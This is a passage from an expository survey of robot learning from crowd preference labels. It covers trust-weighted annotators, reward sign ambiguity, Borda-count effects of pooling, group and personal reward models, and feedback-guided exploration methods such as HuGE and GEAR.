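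With the same 2-point gap and an annotator whose trust is currently 1, a label for A contributes (0.88 − 1) × 2 = −0.24, which raises trust a little. A label for B contributes 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, which lowers it a lot. Someone who guesses gives both labels equally often, so their average contribution is 0.76 and their trust falls until it reaches zero, where the two contributions become −1 and 1 and cancel out. For someone who usually picks the clip with the lower score, the contributions don't cancel at zero, and trust becomes negative.

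Two additions keep this stable. The software limits each trust value to between −1 and 1, then divides them all by the largest absolute value, so the most strongly trusted or distrusted annotator always has a value of 1 or −1. It also gives little-trusted annotators less weight in the reward model's loss, so someone with half the maximum trust has roughly a quarter of the maximum influence on the scores.

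### A reward and its negative

TriTrust-PBRL has the same ambiguity as the Spectral Meta-Learner, with worse consequences for a robot. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves each product $\alpha_k\Delta$ unchanged. The predicted labels also stay the same, so it is impossible to tell from the labels which version is correct. But a policy trained on the reversed scores will be optimised for the worst behaviour. If the correct reward gives 3 points for an open drawer and 1 for a closed one, the reversed reward gives −3 and −1, and the robot will keep the drawer shut.

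Which version the software learns depends on how training begins. Hosseini and colleagues set the last layer of the reward model to zero, so every clip starts with the same score. They also give all annotators the same small trust, 0.01, which becomes 1 after the division. Training then unfolds as follows:

1. With no gaps between scores, trust has a slope of zero and stays put.
2. The reward model learns from everyone equally, so the larger group sets the direction of the scores.
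3. Once gaps appear, trust rises for people who agree with the scores and falls for those who don't.
4. The reward model gives more weight to the people it now agrees with, which reinforces the direction it has taken.

If the reward model instead starts with large random scores, the learner first comes to trust the annotators who happen to agree with those scores, and the same feedback can lock the model into the wrong direction.

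Hosseini and colleagues tested this without a robot. They generated 500 abstract behaviours with known scores and had four simulated annotators each judge 256 pairs. No two annotators judged the same pair. An adversarial annotator tends to prefer the worse behaviour, and a random one guesses. The table gives the share of 200 runs in which the learned scores correlated above 0.5 with the true ones.

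| Annotators | Scores start at zero | Large random scores at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Starting from zero makes the outcome follow the larger group, right or wrong. The random start did better in the last row only because it often failed to follow the adversarial majority.

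The initial gap doesn't have to be exactly zero. When reliable annotators outweighed unreliable ones, the learner still settled on the correct direction at least 92% of the time with typical initial gaps of up to 0.5, about what an ordinary network produces.

A test with ten annotators covered every possible mix of the three types. The scores pointed the right way in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, and in about half when the numbers were equal. So reliable annotators don't need to be a majority of the crowd. People who guess have little effect on the direction, though many of them can make the result less clear when the other two groups are close in size.

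A crowd that shares an illusion can break this condition without malice, because most of its members then answer the affected comparisons as adversaries would. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that external anchors could settle the direction of the reward. A few comparisons with known answers could serve as anchors.

### Policies learned from mixed annotators

Hosseini and colleagues then built the method into PEBBLE and trained simulated robots. Four annotators each judged their own set of comparisons, and each result averages ten runs. With three reliable annotators and one adversary, the differences were large:

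- **Sweeping an object into a hole:** the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the reference reward. RIME reached roughly half of TriTrust-PBRL's success rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero.
- **Opening a door:** TriTrust-PBRL kept a high success rate, while PEBBLE's dropped sharply.
- **Running:** TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, and the best competitor, RIME, scored 570 at most.

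This comparison favours TriTrust-PBRL because RIME and MCP try to detect individual bad labels and were not designed for an adversarial annotator who keeps giving the opposite of the right answer. When a random annotator replaced the adversary, all the methods learned the sweeping task and the gaps between them narrowed.

An experiment with five annotators on a walking robot shows how much information an adversary can supply. With two reliable annotators and three who guessed, the robot scored 263 after 500 comparisons. When an adversary replaced one of the guessers, the robot scored 533. Across four such pairs of crowds, the swap raised the score by an average of 98 points at 500 comparisons but only 36 at 1,000, and the advantage disappeared by 3,000. In one of the four pairs the swap lowered the score, and each score averages only five runs.

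Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the trust parameters with a separate flip rate for each annotator, as in Crowd-BT, and called this the Dawid–Skene baseline. This baseline can in principle describe the same three types of people. On the walking task with two reliable annotators, two guessers and one adversary, it reached about 850 and later dropped to around 700, while TriTrust-PBRL held at about 950. Without the extra weighting, the two guessers kept disturbing the reward model and the score levelled off at about 550.

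The adversaries in these experiments behaved the same way from start to finish. In the abstract test, an annotator who reversed the answer half the time ended up with trust near zero, and one who reversed it a quarter of the time ended up with slightly positive trust. This is sensible, since software cannot undo reversals without knowing which labels they affect, but it limits much of the benefit to people who are consistently wrong.

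Hosseini and colleagues proved that the labels determine the scores and trust values, apart from the sign and a constant, but the proof doesn't cover their robot experiments. It requires annotators to have some comparisons in common, and the simulated annotators in the experiments had none, so only the shared reward model connected them. If one person judged all the clips of a robot kicking and nobody else judged anything similar, the software could reverse both that person's trust value and the scores for kicking and still fit the labels just as well.

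Negative trust can also do harm when there is no single correct answer, because it turns a sincere preference into a vote for its opposite. Removing unusual annotators instead can discard sincere preferences too. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Balancing Quality and Variation* that on subjective tasks, methods for filtering out bad annotators often remove people who disagree.

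### Reliability that depends on the question

All these methods except Deep Crowd-BT describe each person with fixed error rates or a single trust value. But people may know more about some parts of a task than others, so a label's reliability depends on both the person and the subject of the question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) call this *The Expertise Problem*. For example, someone who rides horses might judge a four-legged robot's gait well but not know whether a gripper is holding a plate securely. A single trust value would average the rider's good and bad judgements, giving too little weight to the labels on gait and too much to those on grips.

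Estimates of reliability can also help a learner decide what to ask. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) tested a system that tracks how often each trainer is right and requests feedback on the actions it is most uncertain about. Trainers say whether a single action was right or wrong rather than comparing clips, and the system also receives the task's normal reward.

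In the rule that the system builds on, each "right" from a trainer multiplies the weight of an action by $C/(1-C)$, where $C$ is the probability that the trainer is correct, and each "wrong" divides the weight by the same factor. The factor is 9 for a trainer who is correct 90% of the time. It is 0.43 for one who is correct 30% of the time, so that person's approval counts against the action.

Erskine and colleagues first checked whether estimating $C$ was worthwhile. The system learned poorly when it assumed that a trainer was correct 80% of the time and the true figure was 60%, 40% or 20%. It did well in every case when it estimated the figure from the feedback, and best when it knew the true figure in advance.

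They then simulated four trainers who were correct 90, 80, 60 and 30% of the time. In a small version of Pac-Man, total performance over training was 547 without feedback, 632 with feedback on random actions and 661 with feedback on uncertain ones. In a taxi game with many good routes, the choice of questions made almost no difference. In a simulation of insulin treatment, one virtual adult's blood sugar stayed in the healthy range 61% of the time without feedback, 80% with random questions and 89% with selected ones. These programs stored a separate value for every situation, which is impractical for a robot with many joints.

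Choosing which comparisons to ask about may not help when real people provide the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that selecting informative comparisons usually worked well with a perfect simulated annotator. But on labels from a real crowd, none of the tested methods did better with selected comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the labels well. The methods treated the crowd as a single annotator. The paper suggests that the labels may reflect several distinct preferences, which such methods would struggle to capture.

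## What if annotators disagree because they want different things?

A label that conflicts with the crowd's preference can still be correct for the person who gave it. When people have different aims, pooling their labels produces one reward that depends on how many people prefer a behaviour and hardly at all on how strongly they prefer it. If each label is linked to the person who gave it, a learner can try to group people with similar aims or learn a separate reward for each person, but it then needs enough labels from everyone. Most of the evidence in robotics again comes from simulated annotators.

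### Errors and aims

Suppose annotators compare two clips of a robot carrying a full cup across a room. In clip A it takes five seconds and spills a few drops, and in clip B it takes fifteen seconds and spills nothing. Someone in a hurry picks A, and someone with a new carpet picks B. Both labels are correct because each matches what that person wants. Neither is an error, meaning a label that the annotator would take back after a closer look.

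Anonymous labels can't be used to tell differing preferences from mistakes. If 30% of a crowd want a careful robot, about 30% of the labels go to B. The split is the same if everyone wants speed but reverses 30% of their labels by mistake. Knowing who gave each label helps, because people who prefer B choose it every time, while random errors are spread over everyone. But the same people can also repeat an error, as those who fall for the fake grasp do. Showing them the clip from another angle would change their answers but not the carpet owner's, which reflects a preference.

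The methods in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* may have predicted crowd labels so poorly because the annotators wanted different things. Zhou and Bıyık proposed this explanation in September 2026, calling it likely in their appendix but stating it as the cause in their main text. They did not test it, which they could have done by, for example, fitting each annotator's labels separately. Ordinary mistakes could also have made the labels hard to predict.

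### What pooling does

Say that 60% of a crowd slightly prefer the fast delivery, which is worth 1 point more to each of them, and 40% strongly prefer the careful one, which is worth 5 points more. Averaged over everyone, the careful delivery is better by

$$0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1.4 \text{ points}.$$

If people always choose what they prefer, 60% of the labels favour the fast delivery, and the reward model gives it the higher score. The labels record which clip each person prefers, but not how strongly.

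The result changes if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Those with the slight preference pick the fast delivery only 73% of the time, while the others pick the careful one more than 99% of the time. The fast delivery therefore gets 44% of the labels and loses. People's hesitation gives some information about how strongly they feel, but pooling the labels loses much of it, and the learned gap is only 0.24 points instead of 1.4.

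The example also assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, which no comparison of clips can establish.

### The Borda count

With more than two behaviours, the outcome also depends on which other behaviours the annotators compare. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It proves that when such context exists, ordinary preference learning ranks behaviours by a voting rule called the *Borda count*, which is the average share of labels a behaviour wins against the alternatives.

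The example now has a third delivery, in which the robot crawls and takes five minutes. The 60% who like speed rank the deliveries fast, careful, crawling, from best to worst. The other 40% rank them careful, crawling, fast. Annotators always choose the delivery they prefer.

| Delivery | Wins against fast | Wins against careful | Wins against crawling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
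| Careful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Crawling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The careful delivery now comes first, although 60% of the crowd still prefer the fast one. It leads because it easily beats another delivery that nobody ranks first.

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. If all pairs appear equally often, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when, for every behaviour $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(a)-\hat R(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b),$$

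where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the behaviour with the most wins must get the highest score. In the example the fitted scores are 0.31 for careful, 0 for fast and −1.24 for crawling. The reward model predicts that 58% of people will prefer careful to fast, when only 40% do.

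The proof assumes unlimited labels and a score that training can set freely for each behaviour. A neural network that scores similar clips alike will follow the rule only approximately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that pooling is harmless in some cases. The pooled ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's differences from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every behaviour, apart from some unusual distributions. That condition fails in the cup example, where a minority cares far more than the majority. No method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited labels.

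*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the learned ranking can depend on the mix of alternatives people are shown. In one example, two equally large groups judge three options whose average values are 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third option's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the first option ahead of the second, even with unlimited labels. A robot's current policy largely determines which clips people see, so two behaviours could swap places in the learned ranking as the policy changes, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

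People can also gain by lying under this rule. If a little over a third of the people who want speed falsely said they preferred the crawling delivery to the careful one, the careful delivery's Borda count would drop below 60% and the fast delivery would win.

Software can look for signs of hidden differences in what annotators want, even without their names. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that people judge the option by different standards. They tested the method on chatbot answers that some people had rated for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when each set was analysed alone, but only 53% when the two were combined.

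### Finding a minority

In Crowd-PrefRL, Chhan and colleagues looked for a minority by tracking which person gave each label. They simulated 15 people judging Hopper, a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. The robot trained on the average of two hand-coded rewards, one for each goal, rather than on these people's labels. The researchers paused training after 25,000 and 100,000 steps to collect labels. Each time, all 15 people judged the same 100 pairs of recordings, and the Spectral Meta-Learner calculated a weight for each person from how their labels agreed with everyone else's.

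At 25,000 steps, the weights fell into two clusters, one on each side of zero, which matched the two groups. Recordings with more speed tended to have slightly less height, so the groups often chose differently. By 100,000 steps, the robot had learned to achieve both speed and height. Recordings that were better for one group were usually better for the other, so the two groups gave the same labels and the clusters disappeared.

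Chhan and colleagues used clustering software on a crowd of 150, in which 110 people wanted speed and 40 wanted height. At 25,000 steps, the software found two groups without a preset number of groups. The researchers then combined the labels within each group. The combined labels contradicted the majority's reward 0% of the time and the minority's about 1% of the time, so each group could have had an almost perfect reward. At 100,000 steps, the software found only one group.

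A minority can therefore be detected only while the clips force a choice between speed and height. A team that checks for disagreement late in training could conclude that everyone wants the same thing, then be surprised when the robot faces a situation where the two conflict again.

The clusters lie on opposite sides of zero, which can harm a minority. When the majority's weights are positive, the minority's are negative, so a minority annotator's vote for the higher jump counts against that jump, as it would with a negative trust parameter.

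### Rewards for groups

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, a different team from the one behind *Preference Transformer*, give each group its own reward. Their method, PREC, appeared in July 2026. It uses single clips that people mark as good or bad instead of comparisons, and the company deploying the robot chooses the number of groups in advance. PREC works as follows:

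1. A network learns to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. This produces a compact description of the robot's movements from everyone's clips without using any labels, so wrong labels cannot affect it.
2. The software sets up one small reward model per group, which scores movements from that description.
3. It assigns each person to the group whose reward model best explains that person's labels.
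4. It retrains each reward model on the labels of its own members at full weight and everyone else's at 5%.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 eight times, then trains one policy for each group.

Suppose someone marks three clips as good, good and bad. One group's reward model gives these clips probabilities of 90%, 80% and 30% of being good, so it gives this person's labels a chance of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50%. Another group's reward model gives the clips 40%, 50% and 60%, so it gives the labels a chance of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 8%. The person joins the first group, whose reward model then learns from the three labels. Annotators can be grouped this way even if no two of them judged the same clips.

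The 5% weight for outsiders keeps a reward model from overfitting when its group has only a few members. On a two-legged robot, removing the weight lowered the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of people from 0.48 to 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC with 30 simulated people and four simulated walking and running robots. Each person gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy efficiency, upright posture and a regular gait, and marked a clip as good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Each person gave 50 or 100 labels, depending on the robot. In two further tests, a mixture of faults adapted from *B-Pref* altered 16% of the labels in one and 28% in the other. These percentages include skipped and undecided answers as well as flipped labels.

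PREC sorted the simulated people well, scoring 0.54 with five groups on a standard measure of how cleanly groups separate (the maximum is 1). The best alternative scored 0.27, even though it had access to the three qualities those people cared about and PREC did not. With two groups, the methods scored almost the same, at 0.64 and 0.62.

When no labels were altered, PREC with three or five groups beat both a single shared reward and personal rewards on all four robots. It did better on average satisfaction, satisfaction among the worst-off 30%, and a measure that penalises inequality. The advantage largely persisted when 16% and 28% of the labels were altered. But group rewards do not guarantee that everyone does well, since the worst-off 30% had an average satisfaction of only 0.17 on the four-legged robot.

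PREC groups annotators by their labels, not by their reasons for choosing them. If a fifth of the annotators mistook the fake grasp for a real one, PREC could put them in one group and train a policy that fakes grasps for them.

### Several reward models in one

PrefMoE also uses several reward models, but it doesn't need to know who gave a label. Each of its four "experts" scores the whole clip, and another network, the router, looks at the clip and decides how much each expert should count:

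$$\hat R(A) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A)\,\hat R_k(A), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(A) = 1.$$

If only two experts count, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and they score a clip 4 and 1, the combined score is 3.25. A penalty pushes the router to use all four experts about equally over many clips. Without it, one expert dominated within 1,000 rounds of training.

Yuan and colleagues tested PrefMoE on labels from real people, which is unusual among methods for annotators with different aims. The robots were simulated and learned from a fixed set of recordings. One hundred annotators judged the movement tasks and ten judged the arm tasks. The table gives average scores for the movement tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level, and average success rates for the arm tasks.

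| Reward model | Movement | Arms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.7 | 62.7% |
| RIME, adapted to fixed recordings | 67.3 | 62.5% |
| PrefMoE with one expert | 77.4 | 73.4% |
| PrefMoE with four experts | 84.3 | 74.6% |

Most of the improvement over the standard model came from taking the whole clip into account, which the model does even with a single expert. Using four experts instead of one added 7 points on the movement tasks but hardly anything on the arm tasks, where one expert did better than four at opening a door and closing a window.

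Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between annotators. To check this, they varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With 10 annotators, one expert did about as well as four. With 100, the score fell sharply with one expert but barely changed with four.

This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a larger crowd may also bring more mistakes, and PrefMoE was also less affected by mistakes when it had four experts. When the researchers flipped a further 30% of the labels at random, it kept 88% of its score with four experts and 74% with one.

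PrefMoE also gives each clip a single score. It can learn that people care about balance in some clips and speed in others, but when the person who prefers speed and the person who prefers care disagree about the same two deliveries, it ranks the deliveries the same way for both people.

### Personal rewards

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, infers a reward for each person without training a separate network for everyone. One network converts the comparisons a person has answered into a short list of numbers representing their taste, with an uncertainty for each number. A shared reward model takes the robot's state and this list as inputs, so the same delivery can score high for one person and low for another. The software can estimate a newcomer's list from their answers to some questions.

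The difficulty is that VPL needs many answers from each person. Chhan and colleagues put the number at 7,500 comparisons, which would take six to ten hours at the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took. Kim and colleagues adapted VPL to good-or-bad labels and found that it did worse than PREC with 50 or 100 labels per person, because these were too few to identify anyone's taste. They changed VPL substantially, so the original might have done better.

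They also trained a separate reward model for each person and varied the number of labels on Hopper. With 10 to 50 labels per person, group rewards were generally much better. With 500, personal rewards gave the highest average satisfaction. The single shared reward worked surprisingly well for the worst-off people when labels were scarce, but became much worse for them as the number of labels per person rose from 100 to 500.

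### One reward, a few or many?

A shared reward suits a robot that must behave the same way for everyone, such as a delivery robot in a hospital corridor, or one that cannot identify the person it is serving. It also suits safety rules that shouldn't depend on taste. It needs the fewest labels from each person, and the labels can be anonymous if a Borda ranking is acceptable. A reward that reflects average value needs more than anonymous labels, but Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough for a partial correction.

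Some people would rather protect the worst-off than maximise the average, but it's impossible to tell from comparisons alone who is worst off. Adding 10 points to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, but could turn them from the least satisfied person into the most satisfied. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. Kim and colleagues could measure the satisfaction of the worst-off 30% because they had given their simulated people a common scale.

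Another approach is to look for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) does this by treating the groups' preferences as separate objectives. But many policies can meet that condition, so someone still has to choose among them.

Group rewards are a compromise for products with many users and few labels from each. They require a name or other identifier that links each person's labels, and 50 to 100 labels per person were enough in simulation. They also keep testing manageable. Kim and colleagues give the example of powered exoskeletons, for which US regulators require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. A manufacturer might be able to do all this for five policies but could hardly do it for a separate policy for each wearer.

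Without identifiers, pairwise comparisons may not reveal the groups at all. Suppose half of a crowd ranks the deliveries fast, careful, crawling, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half ranks them careful, fast, crawling and the other half ranks them in reverse. Asking people to choose the best of all three would distinguish the two crowds, because nobody in the first would choose careful and nobody in the second would choose fast. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work that recommends three-way or otherwise richer questions for this reason.

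Personal rewards are most attractive for a robot that serves one person for years, such as a feeding arm or an exoskeleton, because the owner can supply hundreds of labels and has the most to gain. They also prevent other annotators from outvoting the owner. But other people's labels no longer correct the owner's mistakes, and each person's policy needs its own safety checks.

Whichever they choose, designers who treat labels that don't fit as noise may discard legitimate disagreement. Yuan and colleagues found that RIME, adapted to fixed recordings, did worse than the standard reward model on three of five arm tasks. They think it discarded labels on which people had good reason to disagree, although they did not check the discarded labels individually. Such filtering may do the most harm to a small number of people who care a great deal. A wheelchair user who marks down every clip in which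 the robot parks in a doorway will look like an unreliable annotator if nobody else in the crowd minds.

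## Can feedback guide the robot without becoming its objective?

Labels can guide where a robot practises without defining what counts as success. People's comparisons steer exploration, while the policy learns from the robot's own movements. A wrong label may waste practice time, but it doesn't directly reward bad behaviour. Mechanical Turk workers have helped train two physical robots this way. However, the method needs a task with a definite end state, and the main test of its tolerance for labelling errors used only random errors.

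*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) calls this kind of human input "guidance" and distinguishes it from reward shaping, which turns advice into numerical rewards. Marcel Torne, who led the development of one guidance method, told MIT News that with a learned reward, "the agent would take the reward function too seriously" and might get stuck.

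### How HuGE explores

That method is Human Guided Exploration, or HuGE, which Torne and colleagues published in 2023. The designer specifies the goal as a state, such as a kitchen with the microwave and two cabinets open. The robot then repeats the following loop:

1. Annotators see two states that the robot has visited and say which is closer to the goal.
2. A neural network called the goal selector learns from their answers to estimate each state's distance from the goal.
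3. The software draws one visited state, favouring those that seem close to the goal. Torne and colleagues call this state a breadcrumb.
4. The robot starts from its initial position and tries to return to the breadcrumb using its current policy.
5. From there it acts at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
6. The policy learns from the recorded movements, and the new states become available for comparison.

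In the fourth step, the robot stops when it reaches the breadcrumb, runs out of time or gets stuck. Without this rule, the recordings would fill up with actions that make no progress, and the policy would learn to keep the robot where it is.

The goal selector uses the Bradley–Terry model with distances in place of scores. If $d(s,g)$ is the estimated distance from state $s$ to goal $g$, the chance that an annotator says $s_1$ is closer than $s_2$ is

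$$P(s_1 \text{ closer}) = \frac{e^{-d(s_1,g)}}{e^{-d(s_1,g)} + e^{-d(s_2,g)}}.$$

The minus signs follow *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023). The formula printed for HuGE lacks them, so it contradicts the accompanying statement that closer states should get smaller values.

To choose a breadcrumb, the software uses a softmax, which turns the distances into probabilities:

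$$p(s \mid g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(s,g)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha d(s',g)}}.$$

The sum is over all candidate states, and α sets how much weight the software gives the goal selector. Suppose the robot has visited three states, with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3.

| α | State at distance 1 | State at distance 2 | State at distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
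| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

At α = 0 the robot ignores the labels, and at α = 5 it almost always explores from the state that looks best. With a moderate value, it can still make progress when the goal selector is wrong about which state is closest.

### Learning from failed attempts

The policy learns by *hindsight relabelling*, which treats whatever the robot achieved as if it had been the goal. If a robot tries to open a microwave but opens a sliding cabinet instead, the policy can still learn from the attempt as an example of opening the cabinet.

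*Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019) credits Kaelbling with first showing, in 1993, that experience gathered while pursuing one goal can be relabelled for another. The paper introduced goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), the version of this idea that HuGE builds on, in which the policy learns to copy the actions in the relabelled experience.

For each action $a_t$ that the robot took in state $s_t$, the software picks a later state from the same recording and calls it the goal $g$. Training then adjusts the policy π to maximise

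$$\sum \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

so that the action becomes more probable whenever the robot is in that state and has that goal. Since any later state can serve as the goal, a recording of 50 steps yields more than 1,200 examples. The examples contain no human labels and no scores from the goal selector.

Hindsight relabelling alone often leaves the robot far from the goal, because it learns only about places it has already been. On a simulated floor with nine rooms, a robot trained by GCSL never found the target room. It had learned to move around nearby rooms, and when told to reach one on the other side of a wall, it walked into the wall. A robot that sought out unfamiliar places found the target room only after exploring all the others. HuGE's robot went there much more directly.

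Separating feedback from the objective matters most when annotators make a systematic mistake, such as mistaking a robot hand in front of the camera for a grasp. In HuGE, their labels would steer the robot toward fake grasps more often, and it would learn to reproduce one if given it as a goal. But the robot's actual goal would still be a state with the object in its hand, which a fake grasp doesn't achieve.

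This protection depends on how the goal is represented. If the goal is a position measured by the simulator, a fake grasp is clearly different from a real one, but if it is a photograph from the same misleading camera, the policy may not be able to tell them apart either.

### Six simulated tasks

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on two navigation tasks and four tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to push a puck around walls, open three things in a kitchen in order, stack three blocks or build a small castle from four pieces (Bandu). A simulated annotator answered the comparisons using a simple hand-coded reward.

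The table gives the average distance from the goal over four runs. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks. "Learned reward" is based on Christiano and colleagues' method, which trains the policy to maximise a reward model. "Hand-coded reward" trains the policy on the reward that the simulated annotator used. Both use PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Task | HuGE | GCSL | Learned reward | Hand-coded reward |
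|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Bandu | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE came close to the goal on every task. It also roughly matched a version that replaced the goal selector with a precise measure of distance, so the learned estimates were good enough for choosing where to explore.

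The results are weaker evidence about the effect of wrong labels. On all four arm tasks, PPO did poorly even with the reward itself, which contains no labelling errors, so the learned reward's failures there can't simply be blamed on noise. The results do suggest that a crude measure of progress can guide exploration well enough even when it makes a poor objective.

On the four-room task, HuGE needed 40 to 59% fewer labels than DDL, a method in which a person chooses the state to aim for and no goal selector learns from the choice. HuGE needed fewer because its goal selector could apply earlier answers to new states.

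Demonstrations can provide initial training for both parts of the system. The policy copies the demonstrated actions, and the goal selector learns that later moments are usually closer to the goal than earlier ones. In the kitchen, copying five demonstrations left the robot 11.4 from the goal on average, while copying them and then using HuGE left it 0.9 away.

### A crowd in a simulated kitchen

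HuGE's test with a real crowd also used the kitchen task. The 109 annotators were unpaid volunteers in 13 countries, recruited from among the collaborators' acquaintances. From each pair of images of the simulated kitchen, they chose the one closer to having the sliding cabinet, the microwave and the hinged cabinet open. The researchers suggested that each volunteer make 30 comparisons, which took less than two minutes on average, and collected 2,678 labels in total.

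The robot learned better from these labels than from the simulated annotator's. Torne and colleagues suggest that people's answers may have contained more information than the researchers' simple hand-coded reward. Two images of a kitchen are also fairly easy to compare when one shows an extra door open.

The crowd's labels also gave better results than 1,670 labels from four annotators. Torne and colleagues take this as a sign that a wider variety of feedback does no harm. But the crowd supplied 60% more labels, which could have hidden some harm from mistakes or disagreement. The paper doesn't report the crowd's error rate, so the experiment shows that HuGE can work with volunteers' labels but not how many mistakes it can tolerate.

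Each of HuGE's tests on physical robots had only one annotator, according to the paper's appendix, although MIT News reported that the 109 volunteers supplied the data. In one test, a robot arm learned to move socks to the corners of a work area with about 130 labels. The paper gives the training time as 20 hours in one passage and about 30 in another. In the other test, the robot learned to draw the letter U on an erasable board in about six hours, with 150 labels.

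Both robots learned from camera images and started with five imperfect demonstrations. After each attempt, machinery put the socks back and erased the board. Exploration was especially hard in the drawing task because every stray movement left a mark. The researchers kept the random exploration short and let the robot explore further only gradually.

### GEAR and learning without resets

Resetting the robot and its surroundings after every attempt is easy in simulation but laborious in a living room. Balsells and colleagues removed most of this work with GEAR (Guided Exploration for Autonomous Reinforcement learning), in which the robot alternates between practising going to the goal and going back to the start. Hindsight relabelling suits this because one policy can learn both directions.

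Without resets, though, the robot may be unable to reach a breadcrumb. Suppose a robot moved a bowl from the middle of the table to a promising position an hour ago, but has since pushed it against a wall. The robot may not have learned how to move the bowl from the wall to that position. HuGE would probably still choose that position, because its goal selector uses only the distance to the goal.

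GEAR therefore filters the candidates before choosing:

1. It takes a sample of states that the robot has visited.
2. A second model estimates how often the relabelled recordings contain a path from the robot's current state to each candidate.
3. GEAR discards candidates for which this estimate is below a threshold.
4. It draws a subgoal from the remaining candidates by softmax, as HuGE does.
5. If no candidate remains, the robot explores at random.

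In the earlier example with distances of 1, 2 and 3, suppose the robot has never reached the closest state from where it is now. GEAR removes that state, and at α = 1 the other two have probabilities of 73% and 27%.

The threshold needs tuning. If it is too low, the robot attempts things it can't do, and if it is too high, it keeps repeating familiar movements. On a four-room task, a threshold of 5 worked well, and 1, 10 and 20 gave no improvement. Balsells and colleagues warn that how often a path appears is a valid measure of reachability only for a small set of systems that move slowly and stay put when left alone.

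In simulation, GEAR learned all four tasks and clearly outperformed HuGE. On a pushing task, the robot reached a much larger share of GEAR's subgoals than of HuGE's, even though GEAR changed the subgoal every five steps and HuGE set only one per attempt. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) uses a similar safeguard without human feedback, gradually excluding areas the robot proves unable to reach.

### Physical robots taught by a crowd

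Balsells and colleagues then trained two physical robots with labels from Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a screening test. The TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, learned to cross a room full of obstacles in both directions. Forty workers gave it 453 labels over eight hours, or roughly one a minute. A Franka robot arm learned to push a bowl between two corners of a small arena. Twenty-two workers gave it 200 labels in one hour.

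Each person answered only about ten comparisons, far too few for most methods that estimate how reliable each person is, and GEAR did not estimate this.

Both robots learned their tasks with crowd feedback as part of their training, but each also started with about ten demonstrations and practised on its own between labels. The published results don't include a run on either robot without the crowd's labels, so it isn't clear how much the labels contributed.

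The training also needed some human help, with someone nudging the bowl out of a corner roughly every half hour. An overhead camera tracked the TurtleBot and helped it avoid collisions. Balsells and colleagues acknowledge that exploration on physical robots can be unsafe. A misleading label might send an arm towards a fragile object, which could cause damage as well as delay.

### Does bad feedback only slow learning?

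Torne and colleagues write that when feedback is wrong or absent, exploration suffers but the policy still converges to the optimal solution. Their main evidence is a test on the four-room task, in which they added random noise to the distances that the simulated annotator compared. More noise slowed learning, but the robot still learned to reach the goal just as accurately.

At one noise level, the goal selector gave its highest estimates to three separate areas, only one of which contained the goal. The robot learned to reach all three. Torne and colleagues argue that a policy trained to maximise those estimates could have settled in one of the wrong areas. This is plausible, but they illustrated it with a map of the estimates and didn't run a reward-learning method with the same noise.

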